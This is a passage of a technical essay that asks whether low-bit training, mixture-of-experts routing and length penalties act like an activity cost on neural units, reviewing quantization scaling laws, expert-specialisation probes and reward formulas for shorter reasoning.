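Rounding turns a smooth line into a staircase, whose slope is zero almost everywhere, so an exact gradient would leave the weights unchanged. The usual remedy, a straight-through estimator, treats the staircase as a straight line when computing the gradient. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes an example in which the optimizer keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, the model makes its predictions with a version rounded to 4 bits, and the gradient from that version updates the 32-bit copy. This gradient penalizes rounding error only indirectly, through the loss, which is low only if the predictions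 are still good after rounding.

### What rounding penalizes

A simple way to round activations is to give them one shared scale, set by the largest. With b bits, the gap between neighbouring permitted values is

step = max|x| / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

With 8 bits, the step between representable values is the largest value divided by 127. If the largest value is 3,818, the step is about 30, and every value between −15 and 15 becomes zero, including ordinary values near 1. If the largest value were 5, the step would be about 0.04, and a value of 1 would become 0.98. BitNet b1.58, a language model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, uses 8-bit activations with a shared scale during training, according to *Bitnet.cpp* (2025).

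Rounding does the most damage when one activation is far larger than the rest, not when average activity is high. If one unit in a layer of 4,000 has an activation of 3,818 and the rest are near 1, total activity is about 7,800, and rounding sets all the smaller activations to zero. If all the activations are instead between 40 and 50, total activity is about 180,000, but rounding changes none of them by more than 0.2.

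For small steps, there is a simple approximation of the harm. If the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly across a step, they add on average about

(step² / 24) · Σᵢ Hᵢ

to the loss. Here Hᵢ is the curvature of the loss with respect to activation i, which measures how sharply the loss rises as that activation's error grows. Training with rounding therefore favours a narrow range of values and predictions that tolerate noise. Raising any activation except the largest leaves the step unchanged. There is no charge on overall size either. If a model halves all its activations and doubles the weights that read them, step² falls to a quarter and the curvature rises fourfold, so their product stays the same.

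For weights, *WinQ* (2026) offers a related hypothesis that low-bit training tends to reach regions where the loss is flat. In its experiments, rounding error grew from 16% of the weights' norm at 4 bits to 70% at 1 bit.

A limit on range can even favour more activity, because spreading a response over more units lowers the maximum. The activations (8, 0, 0, 0) and (4, 4, 4, 4) have the same sum of squares, but the second has half the maximum and twice the total activity. Rounding leaves exact zeros unchanged, however, so it doesn't always discourage silent units.

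Noise might also lead more units to stay inactive. *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks* (2014) found that adding random noise to the hidden activations of small image-recognition networks made their representations sparser and less correlated. This is plausibly because a ReLU unit well below its threshold still outputs zero when noise is added, while an active unit passes the noise on. But this noise did not shrink along with the activations, whereas rounding error does when the activations share a scale. Many language models also use activation functions smoother than ReLU, which block noise less completely.

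### Low precision as a loss of parameters

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 language models at 3 to 16 bits. They started from a standard formula, in which the loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D grow, and replaced N with an effective number:

L = A · N_eff^(−α) + B · D^(−β) + E

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

P is the number of bits per weight, and A, B, E, α, β and γ are fitted constants. With the fitted γ of about 2.7, and leaving out a small offset, a model with a billion parameters performs at 8 bits like one with 950 million, and at 4 bits like one with 780 million. Rounding the activations and rounding attention's keys and values each multiply N_eff by a similar factor.

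Activations were harder to round than weights. Runs with 3-bit activations often diverged, but runs with 3-bit weights were stable. This was partly because the activations shared one scale while each channel of weights had its own. Activations were still more sensitive when both had the same kind of scale.

If low precision works like a loss of parameters, it resembles limited width, which favours mixed units, more than limited energy. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective parameter count to model training with very few bits. But this count only summarises the loss. Kumar and colleagues' formula fitted held-out runs slightly better when it also reduced the effective amount of data, and neither version describes what individual units do.

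Kumar and colleagues also quantized models after training them in 16 bits. The loss added by quantization grew roughly as D^0.51 / N^0.34, so doubling the training tokens (D) raised it by about 42%, while doubling the parameters (N) lowered it by about 21%. Beyond a certain amount of text, further training made the quantized model worse even as the 16-bit model improved. For models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per parameter, the effect became noticeable at around 5 bits. *Scaling Laws for Precision* suggests that longer training packs more information into the weights, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) reports that Ouyang and colleagues likewise found that fully trained models suffer more from low-bit quantization than undertrained ones.

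Ordinary training doesn't seem to make models tolerant of rounding. But Kumar and colleagues found that models trained in low precision lost less performance when their weights were later rounded further, which is good evidence that rounding during training shapes what a model learns.

### Models trained with few bits

Kumar and colleagues estimated from these experiments, on models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, that 7 to 8 bits make the best use of compute. They expected that models below 4 bits would have to be more than four times larger to compensate. Developers have since trained larger models with fewer bits.

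Training in 8-bit floating point is now common, according to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, mostly in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The model's loss stayed within 1% of an 8-bit model's for most of training and ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the 8-bit model, but was about three points behind on coding. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) uses the same method on a larger model and reports an average loss gap of less than 0.4% compared with stretches of 16-bit training.

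The recipe works partly by limiting how much precision other values lose to an outlier. NVFP4 gives every block of 16 values its own scale, so a value of 3,818 would still round ordinary values in its block to zero, but not the thousands outside it. When computing weight gradients, NVIDIA also applies a rotation that spreads outliers over several values. It kept 16% of the linear layers in 16 bits because training diverged with all of them in 4 bits. It also kept embeddings, normalisation and attention scores in higher precision.

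Other developers restrict 4-bit numbers to part of the model. DeepSeek-V4 used 4-bit quantization-aware training only after pretraining, for the weights of its experts (the sub-networks of a mixture-of-experts model) and for one part of attention. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking also store expert weights in 4 bits, but not attention or the embeddings. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines 4-bit expert weights with 8-bit activations, according to *VR-SparseQuant* (2026). Rounding only the weights does not directly limit how active the units are.

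BitNet b1.58 has even coarser weights. In *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* (2024), a 3-billion-parameter version reached a perplexity of 9.91, compared with 10.04 for a full-precision model of the same size. The *BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (2025) describes a 2-billion-parameter version trained on 4 trillion tokens and claims it performs on par with full-precision models of similar size. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites a 20-billion-parameter model with three-valued weights. These results don't contradict Kumar and colleagues' estimate, because that estimate assumed equally few bits for weights and activations.

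Restricting weights to three values also makes many of them zero. In *TernaryLM* (2026), between 45% and 62% of the weights in each transformer layer were zero. But a unit with many zero weights can still respond strongly to every input through its other weights.

### Inside low-precision models

Most studies of how low precision affects a model's internals compare a trained model with a rounded copy. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that rounding to 4 or 8 bits left the number of dead neurons largely unchanged. The effect on redundancy varied by model. The 16-bit Phi-2 had more pairs of correlated neurons than its rounded copies, but Llama-2-7B showed little difference.

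*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) trained a linear classifier to distinguish 16-, 8- and 4-bit copies of a model using their residual streams. The classifier was almost always right, even when the vectors all had the same length. Rounding therefore shifts the stream's direction recognisably, but this result doesn't show that sparsity changes. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tracks features with a sparse autoencoder, a form of dictionary learning, and warns that good predictions can hide damage to the features. It also notes that little work has studied such methods in compressed models.

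Rounding a model after training can't show how rounding affects learning. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) comes closer because it follows models as they train in 4 bits. It tracks how many values round to zero and measures kurtosis, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest. Some blocks contained outliers even when the kurtosis of the whole set was moderate. *pQuant* (2026) trained a model with both a low-bit and an 8-bit branch, and the model came to rely more on the 8-bit branch, which preserves outliers. In both cases, the limited range of low-bit formats doesn't seem to eliminate extreme values.

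No known study has trained matched models in low and full precision and compared how sparse their units are or how many concepts each unit responds to. NVIDIA's two 12-billion-parameter models would suit such a comparison, although the baseline uses 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit.

### Verdict

Low precision is not a substitute for an activity cost, even when the rounding happens during training.

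| Condition | Does low precision meet it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | Partly, if training rounds the activations and not just the weights |
| 2. Operates during learning | Only if the rounding happens during training |
| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | No. With a shared scale, the error depends on the largest activation |
| 4. Resists rescaling | No charge on overall size to escape |
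| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | Yes, but it can favour spreading a strong response over several |
| 6. Strong enough | At very few bits, but good recipes keep the effect on the loss small |

Low precision fails condition 3, and this failure is decisive because an ordinary unit can respond to every input without making the rounding any coarser. The penalty falls mainly on the few largest values, and engineers reduce it by using smaller blocks and higher precision where it matters most.

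## Mixture-of-experts routing as a fixed activity budget

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model splits a feed-forward layer into many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Weight decay, limited width and low precision, by contrast, all allow a unit to respond to every token. A forum post, *Sparse Efficiency vs. Superposition*, describes the MoE design as a small step towards brain-like efficiency and predicts that it will weaken superposition, as Elhage and colleagues also expected. An MoE layer has few active units, but it is less clear whether the limit on them works like a metabolic constraint, or whether it is what makes the units more selective.

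### How a router chooses experts

A router computes a score for each expert from the token's vector x, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The layer runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs:

y = Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and the weight gᵢ is zero for every expert outside the top k. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, their probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If k = 2, the layer runs only the first two. Many models rescale the chosen weights to sum to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27 here. The other two experts do no computation, so their units contribute nothing.

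*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) defines routing sparsity as the number of active experts divided by the total, so a lower number means sparser routing. The last column below multiplies the paper's expert counts by the number of units in each expert.

| Model | Experts per layer | Active per token | Routing sparsity | Units that run in a layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 28,672 of 114,688 |
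| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 8,192 of 65,536 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0.125 | 11,520 of 92,160 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0.06 | 6,144 of 98,304 |

Newer open models are sparser still. DeepSeek-V4-Flash uses 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token, or 4.6%, according to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026). The share of routed experts used must be lower, because the 13 billion include attention and other parts that run for every token.

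### Keeping the experts equally busy

Without some correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest undertrained, as Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, explain. Engineers prevent this with load balancing. One common method adds a term to the loss:

α · N · Σₑ fₑPₑ

For each expert e, fₑ is the share of tokens it receives and Pₑ is its average probability. The coefficient α sets the strength of the term. With four experts and k = 1, the term equals α if the experts share the tokens equally, and 4α if one expert receives every token with certainty.

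This term can work against the prediction loss, which favours sending each token to the expert that handles it best. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on Meituan's 560-billion-parameter model, warns that if balancing dominates, the router's weights for all experts become alike and it stops distinguishing between tokens. The report recommends keeping the balancing gradient below a tenth of the prediction gradient.

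Another method gives each expert a bias that the router adds to that expert's score when choosing the top k. The bias rises when the expert receives too few tokens and falls when it receives too many. *DeepSeek-V4* combines this method with a weak balancing loss within each text. In the model's first few blocks, a fixed formula replaces the learned choice and assigns experts according to the token's identity.

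### A cap on experts compared with a charge on activity

Routing limits activity more directly than anything in the previous sections. For each token, about 94% of the units in a Qwen3-30B-A3B layer don't run, and shrinking the activations doesn't loosen this limit.

But a fixed k sets a minimum as well as a maximum. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it gives every token the same amount of expert computation, however hard the token is. If k is 8, the model runs eight experts for a difficult technical term and eight for a comma that it could have predicted with one. An energy limit like the brain's, which mainly constrains average firing, would let the model use fewer experts on the comma and more elsewhere.

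Routing limits how many experts are active, not how many units respond, so it differs from the brain's budget, which limits spikes. Activity inside a chosen expert is as unrestricted as in a dense layer, and all 768 units in a Qwen3 expert can respond at once.

Load balancing pushes experts to process equal shares of tokens, which an energy penalty would not do. In a perfectly balanced Qwen3 layer, each expert would receive 6.25% of all tokens. If tennis makes up one token in 1,000, more than 98% of the tokens sent to an expert that handled all of it would still come from other text. An energy penalty would allow a tennis expert to stay inactive until tennis came up, as a neuron can. Balancing therefore prevents experts from each handling only one rare topic, though individual units within an expert can still do so.

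The resemblance to the brain is stronger in how engineers choose N and k. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) notes that adding experts without running more of them takes hardly any extra computation but takes memory, much as a silent neuron takes upkeep but no energy for spikes. In the earlier counting problem, having many neurons with few active worked best when spikes took a lot of energy and upkeep took little. Engineers make a similar trade when they build more and more experts but run only a few. They do this before training, though, so the model doesn't learn how to balance activity against accuracy.

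### Budgets that vary by token

Some designs let a model use more computation on some tokens than on others. In a mixture-of-depths model, a router in each block scores the tokens of a text. A fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens go through the block, and the rest skip it with their vectors unchanged. The total computation for the text is fixed, so the score a token needs to enter a block depends on the scores of the other tokens.

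LongCat-Flash does something similar with zero-computation experts, which return their input unchanged. Each layer has 512 real experts and 256 zero-computation ones, and the router always picks 12 from the combined pool. Anywhere from none to all of those 12 can be real experts.

LongCat-Flash's developers set the average at eight, and a bias enforces it. At each step, the bias of real expert i changes by

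μ · (target share − actual share)

where μ is a small constant and the shares are fractions of all the slots that the router fills. The target is 8/12 divided among 512 experts, or 0.13% each. If real experts run too often, their biases fall, and they have to outscore the free experts by a wider margin to be chosen. This margin is effectively a price for running an expert, and it keeps adjusting until average use matches the budget. Ramirez and colleagues proposed the same kind of adjustment for penalties in general.

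An explicit constraint on computation seems to be necessary. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* says that without one the model tends to use the zero-computation experts too little. This is good evidence that ordinary training has no implicit penalty on computation, since such a penalty would have favoured those experts.

With the constraint, the number of real experts per token varied widely, averaging 8 with a standard deviation of about 3. In the first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation got fewer real experts than other tokens. In a smaller test, varying the number of experts around an average of 8 gave a consistently lower validation loss than using 8 for every token.

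The savings on any one token are limited. LongCat-Flash activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion parameters per token, averaging about 27 billion. Its layer sizes imply that using one more real expert in each of the 28 layers adds about 1.06 billion parameters. The lower figure therefore corresponds to a token that uses no real experts in any layer, which still activates 69% of the average.

The number of active experts can vary without a penalty for using more of them. Under top-p routing, the layer runs the smallest set of experts whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Sparsity Saves Compute, Not Samples* (2026) reports small synthetic experiments with four experts and p = 0.7, in which one set of models used 1.21 experts on average after training on 8,000 examples and 1.03 after 800,000. The experiments don't identify the cause, but a more confident router would need fewer experts to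 reach p, even with no pressure to reduce computation.

Zero-computation experts resemble a metabolic constraint more closely than a fixed k does, because they discourage computation through a routing bias and limit only its average. But the bias applies to whole experts, which in LongCat-Flash have 2,048 units each, whether those units respond strongly, weakly or not at all. The bias also acts on the choice of experts and is separate from the prediction loss, so it produces no gradient that would train a unit to respond less.

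### More experts in a toy model

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, added routing to the toy model of superposition. Each expert has a few hidden dimensions of its own, so two features can interfere only if the same expert represents both.

Their main comparison used 100 equally important features and gave every model 20 hidden dimensions in total.

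| Model | Dimensions per expert | Active experts | Active dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 20 | – | 20 |
| 4 experts | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 experts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 experts | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and the number fell as the number of experts grew. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that sparser routing gives more monosemantic features. But routing sparsity was nearly the same in the three MoE models, at 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, and so was the number of active dimensions. The models differed in how finely the router could divide the inputs. It can choose one expert of four in 4 ways and five of 20 in 15,504 ways.

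Chaudhari and colleagues' measure of features per dimension may also understate superposition. It adds up the experts' scores, weighted by how much the model uses each expert, and divides the total by k. This works if the weights are the experts' chances of being chosen, which add up to k. But they also describe the weights as average routing weights, which add up to 1. In that case, dividing by k would make superposition in the 20-expert model appear to be a fifth of its actual value.

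A second set of experiments did make routing sparser. Each model ran one expert of fixed width at a time, and the number of experts rose from one to two or three. Elhage and colleagues had found that dense models switch abruptly between dropping a feature and overlapping it with others. That abrupt switch largely disappeared, and most experts had less superposition than the dense model. But the total number of dimensions grew while the number of active dimensions again stayed the same. Neither set shows what happens when a model only runs fewer of its units.

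In the main comparison, the mixture-of-experts models had less superposition than the dense model but a higher loss at every level of feature sparsity, although the gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts increased. Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" if they don't overlap, even if each one involves several units. Their results therefore concern interference between features more than the selectivity of single units.

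### Probing single units in 12 models

Herbst and colleagues tested single units in real language models, six dense and six MoE. They used 58 concepts, including parts of speech, pieces of LaTeX (a typesetting language), elements of code and simple text properties such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half with the concept and half without.

They then trained probes on only 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 units, picking the units whose average activation differed most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it. If a single unit predicts the concept almost as well as 64 do, the network has probably devoted a unit to it, whereas a concept that takes many units to predict is spread across them.

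The MoE models did better than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. Their advantage was largest at one unit, where the best expert often came close to a perfect F1 score, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of cases found. The advantage appeared in all four categories of concepts, but it was smaller for Mixtral, which has a routing sparsity of 0.25, than for sparser models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B.

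An MoE model has far more total parameters than a dense model with the same number of active parameters, so its size alone might explain the result. Herbst and colleagues addressed this by comparing OLMoE-1B-7B with OLMo-7B, a dense model of about the same total size. OLMoE did better, even though OLMo-7B uses seven times as many parameters per token.

That comparison doesn't equalise the number of units. Based on the published dimensions, OLMoE has about 1.05 million feed-forward units and OLMo-7B has about 350,000, because each of OLMoE's units has fewer weights. A model with three times as many units has more chances to contain a good detector for any given concept.

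The probes on MoE models also used only the tokens that the router had sent to the expert under test, because an expert has no effect on tokens it never receives. But Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before applying this filter, and the filter can undo the balance. Suppose a router sends an expert 90% of 2,500 tokens with a concept and 5% of 2,500 tokens without it. The expert then receives 2,250 tokens with the concept and 125 without it. A probe that always predicts the concept is present would have an F1 score of 0.97 on these tokens, compared with 0.67 on the balanced set. A high score could therefore partly reflect how the router distributed the tokens.

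Selecting the best result may also favour MoE models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues reported the best layer of a dense model and the best expert of an MoE model. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts, while the dense Qwen3-4B has 36 layers. After filtering, an average Qwen3 expert would have had about 310 tokens per concept, a quarter of them for testing. If Herbst and colleagues used the same test scores to choose the best expert, some experts would have ranked first partly by luck.

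The models also differ in training. Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B come from different developers, and their experts have 14,336 and 768 units, respectively. Herbst and colleagues also ran Mixtral at 8-bit precision and the other models at 16-bit. Any of these differences could explain the trend with routing sparsity.

The study shows that routing and the units behind it together often isolate a concept well, but not how much of this is due to the units.

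### What experts specialise in

Herbst and colleagues also had a language model write short descriptions of several hundred experts, based on the texts to which each expert contributed most. They used a second prompt to test whether each description could pick out new examples, and most descriptions scored above 0.8. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and another continues legal and patent documents. When the researchers wrote sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts, each expert was usually among the largest contributors to the word it should promote. The router left each expert out 80% of the time on sentences written for other experts. The researchers conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects such as biology.

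Lasy and colleagues found less clear specialisation in one of the same models. For each expert, they took the 20 sparse-autoencoder features that best predicted whether the router would choose it, and grouped all features into about 50 topics. The 20 features would all fall in one topic if the expert had a single specialism, and in about 17 topics if they were random. On average, they fell in 10.8 topics in OLMoE's layer 15 and 11.3 in a layer of gpt-oss-20b.

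Both results can be right. Herbst and colleagues described an expert by its strongest contributions, while Lasy and colleagues looked at everything that leads the router to choose it. An expert could have its largest effect on LaTeX brackets and still be chosen mostly for other tokens, as the tennis arithmetic suggests it must be.

Lasy and colleagues offer two explanations for the mixture. Topics that rarely appear together can share an expert with little interference, much as features share dimensions. Load balancing may also split up a topic, because a small batch of text covers few topics and the router has to spread it over all the experts. The second explanation is weaker for a model like OLMoE, whose 4-million-token batches contain many different texts. It fits better where developers enforce balance within each text, as they do to some extent in DeepSeek-V4.

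Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, also find that single experts respond to unrelated concepts. They argue that the sequence of experts a token passes through is more meaningful. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon takes different paths depending on whether it introduces a list, separates hours from minutes or marks a type in Python code. In gpt-oss-20b, "overseas" shares a path with Chinese words of the same meaning.

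Some of this precision comes from the number of paths. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion paths even counting only the top expert in each layer, and tokens on the same path have been sent to the same expert nine times in a row. Ye and colleagues also formed groups across layers from the part of the residual stream that the router can't read, and at least 95% of these were interpretable too. But these groups mostly repeated a single token, whereas groups based on what the router reads combined different tokens with a shared function. *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) likewise found paths for punctuation, names and verbs of speech, without any training objective designed to produce them.

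*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared individual units across subjects such as mathematics, medicine and code. It ranked the units in six models by the size of their contributions and took the top 6.25% for each subject. Two samples of text from the same subject shared 58 to 74% of these units, while samples from different groups of text shared 15 to 24%. Units important for only one group were concentrated in a minority of experts, which the router tended to favour for that group. Most experts still served several subjects.

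Many important units also took part in several kinds of text. Only 28 to 40% of a group's top units were exclusive to it, although this understates their selectivity because some of the nine groups covered the same subject in different formats. Even so, units are more specialised than a random selection would be.

*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) reports a similar result for whole experts. In six models, the differences between experts were about as large as the variation within a single expert, which doesn't fit a strict division of labour. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) adds that routing needn't follow human categories unless training includes an explicit objective for doing so.

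### Verdict

Fixed routing produces sparse activity by construction, but it does not replace a penalty on activity. Penalizing the use of experts that do computation, as in LongCat-Flash, brings routing closer to such a penalty.

| Condition | Fixed number of experts | Zero-computation experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Depends on activity for each input | No. The token determines which experts run, but not how many | Partly, through the number of real experts |
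| 2. Operates during learning | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Rises with each unit of activity | No. Activity inside a chosen expert is free | No. It rises with each expert that runs |
| 4. Resists rescaling | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Distinguishes individual neurons | Between experts, but not within one | Between experts, but not within one |
| 6. Strong enough | Yes. Most units don't run for a given token | Yes, with a controller that enforces the average |

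If units in MoE models are more selective, it is more likely because routing divides the data among them than because it limits their activity. The two effects are hard to separate in a balanced model, because if one expert in 16 runs for each token, each expert also processes one token in 16. If a router picked experts at random, the layer would run just as few units, but every expert would process every kind of text, and its units would be under little more pressure to specialise than those in a dense layer.

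The available evidence is thin but points the same way. In Chaudhari and colleagues' main comparison, superposition fell as the router's choices became finer, while the number of active dimensions stayed about the same. OLMo-1B, a dense model, has 8,192 feed-forward units in each layer, as many as OLMoE-1B-7B runs for each token, so any advantage OLMoE's units have over OLMo-1B's can't come from running fewer of them. Training two models that differ only in whether routing is learned or random would test this directly.

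## Compute limits and penalties on the length of answers

Engineers use expert routing and low-bit formats to get more out of a limited amount of computation. Because computation is limited, developers also have to end training before the model has learned everything it could, and they prefer designs that need less computation to run. Some also train reasoning models to give shorter answers by lowering the reward for long ones, and this penalty, unlike the cost of electricity, is part of the training signal.

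### Ending training early

Training a dense transformer with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. For each parameter and token, the forward pass uses one multiplication and one addition, and computing the gradients takes about four more operations. With a fixed compute budget, developers must choose between a larger model and more text.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best balance. They described the final loss with the formula that Kumar and colleagues later adapted for low precision:

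L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal model would have. The second term comes from the model's limited size, and the third from stopping training before the model converges. If α and β are equal, the loss for a given budget is lowest when these two terms are equal, which gives D/N = (B/A)^(1/α). With α = 0.35 and B = 2.85A, the values in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. The best ratio depends on the data, and *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a ratio of 10 to 12.

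Under this formula, more compute lowers the minimum achievable loss. With both exponents at 0.35, doubling the compute budget reduces the last two terms by about 11%. But the budget limits only the number of parameters (N) times the number of training tokens (D), and a dense model performs just as many operations when some of its units output zero.

A short training run favours whatever the model learns fastest. Suppose the best value for a weight w is 1, but the weight matters on only a fraction p of tokens, so its average loss is p(1 − w)²/2. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.1, a weight that starts at zero is almost 1 after 1,000 steps if p is 0.1, but only 0.095 if p is 0.001. AdamW narrows this gap by scaling up small gradients.

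Language models seem to learn simple patterns first. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested the Pythia models on artificial text that matched real text only in how often single tokens or pairs of tokens occur. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models are good at capturing such statistics early in training and capture more complex structure later. But a model may still need many active units for a pattern it learns quickly.

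Activity can even speed up learning. If AdamW changes each outgoing weight by about η per step, an output that depends on units with activations hᵢ can change by up to about η · Σ|hᵢ| per step. Ten units with an activation of 1 can therefore correct an error ten times as fast as one such unit, although an L1 penalty on activations would be ten times as large. This calculation ignores everything else that affects learning speed, but it suggests that a short training run is more likely to favour activity than to discourage it.

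### Designs that are cheap to run

A model generates each new token by reading the keys and values of all earlier tokens from a cache. *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) explains that the time this takes limits how fast the model can generate text. In the original transformer, every attention head stores its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set. In latent attention, the model stores a compressed vector instead of the full keys and values.

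*Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026) gives the savings for two models:

| Model | Design | Cache per token and layer | With separate keys and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 64 query heads share 8 sets | 4,096 bytes | 32,768 bytes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent attention | 1,152 bytes | 65,536 bytes |

Developers chose these designs by weighing computing resources against quality, somewhat as natural selection favours bodies that use less energy but still work. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) notes that an earlier design, in which all heads share a single set of keys and values, made models worse. Giving each group of heads its own shared set recovered some of the lost quality and kept the cache small.

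The cache takes up the same space whether it holds zeros or large numbers, so a smaller cache doesn't require less activity, or less computation. According to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), DeepSeek's latent attention, which shrinks the cache, takes four times as much arithmetic as ordinary attention.

Choosing among a few designs also provides much less information than the gradient does. The design still affects the learned weights indirectly, because eight query heads that share keys must all compute their attention scores from the same key vectors. This constraint is more like a limit on width than a limit on energy.

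Distillation is another way to reduce the computation a model uses. Developers train a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student uses less computation per token because it has fewer parameters. But this training does not penalize activity, and the student can also learn habits that waste computation. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) asked a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 what 1 + 1 is. It produced more than a page of reasoning, including discussion of binary numbers, set theory and Euclid, before answering 2.

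### Charging for each token

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that if the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a correct answer gets the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) proves, for a simplified model of reasoning, that such rewards lead to unnecessarily long reasoning.

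Arora and Zanette changed the reward to

reward = 1 − α · σ((length − mean) / SD) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The mean and standard deviation (SD) describe the lengths of the correct answers to the same problem. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) keeps the penalty between 0 and α, so with α below 1, a long correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

Suppose the model gives two correct answers, with 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, and one wrong answer. The correct answers have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 1,000. Training uses each answer's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward of the other answers.

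| Answer | Reward, α = 0 | Advantage, α = 0 | Reward, α = 0.2 | Advantage, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.946 | 0.519 |
| Correct, 3,000 tokens | 1 | 0.5 | 0.854 | 0.381 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.9 |

The gradient of each answer's log-probability, multiplied by that answer's advantage, determines how the weights change. Training therefore reinforces the short answer more than the long one. Without the wrong answer, the short answer's advantage would be 0.092 and the long answer's would be −0.092, so training would make the long answer less likely.

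Arora and Zanette trained the distilled 7-billion-parameter model on 3,200 maths problems and tested it on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and a competition (AIME 2024). Each cell gives the average number of tokens and the share of correct answers:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,626; 92.6% | 4,044; 93.3% | 13,173; 55.7% |
| α = 0 (no penalty) | 1,346; 93.6% | 3,340; 92.7% | 11,725; 53.7% |
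| α = 0.1 | 813; 91.7% | 2,824; 92.1% | 10,893; 51.3% |
| α = 0.2 | 249; 88.9% | 1,978; 88.3% | 9,209; 53.3% |
| α = 0.4 | 106; 82.3% | 1,719; 83.3% | 9,832; 51.3% |

Answers became shorter even without a penalty, so the fair baseline is α = 0. Compared with that, α = 0.2 reduced length by 82% on the easiest problems and 21% on the hardest. The penalty thus shortened answers most where the extra tokens were least needed, but accuracy also fell by more than four points on GSM8K and MATH500. AIME has only 30 problems, so small differences in accuracy there mean little.

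A simpler reward subtracts a fixed amount λ for every token, whether or not the answer is correct. According to *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025), a large λ can make a model collapse into short, wrong answers. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), λ = 0.005 cut a 1-billion-parameter model's average answer on GSM8K from 78.4 to 29.4 tokens. The average reward rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, even though accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%.

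Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, set a budget B for the average length and let the price adjust:

λ ← λ + η · (average length / B − 1)

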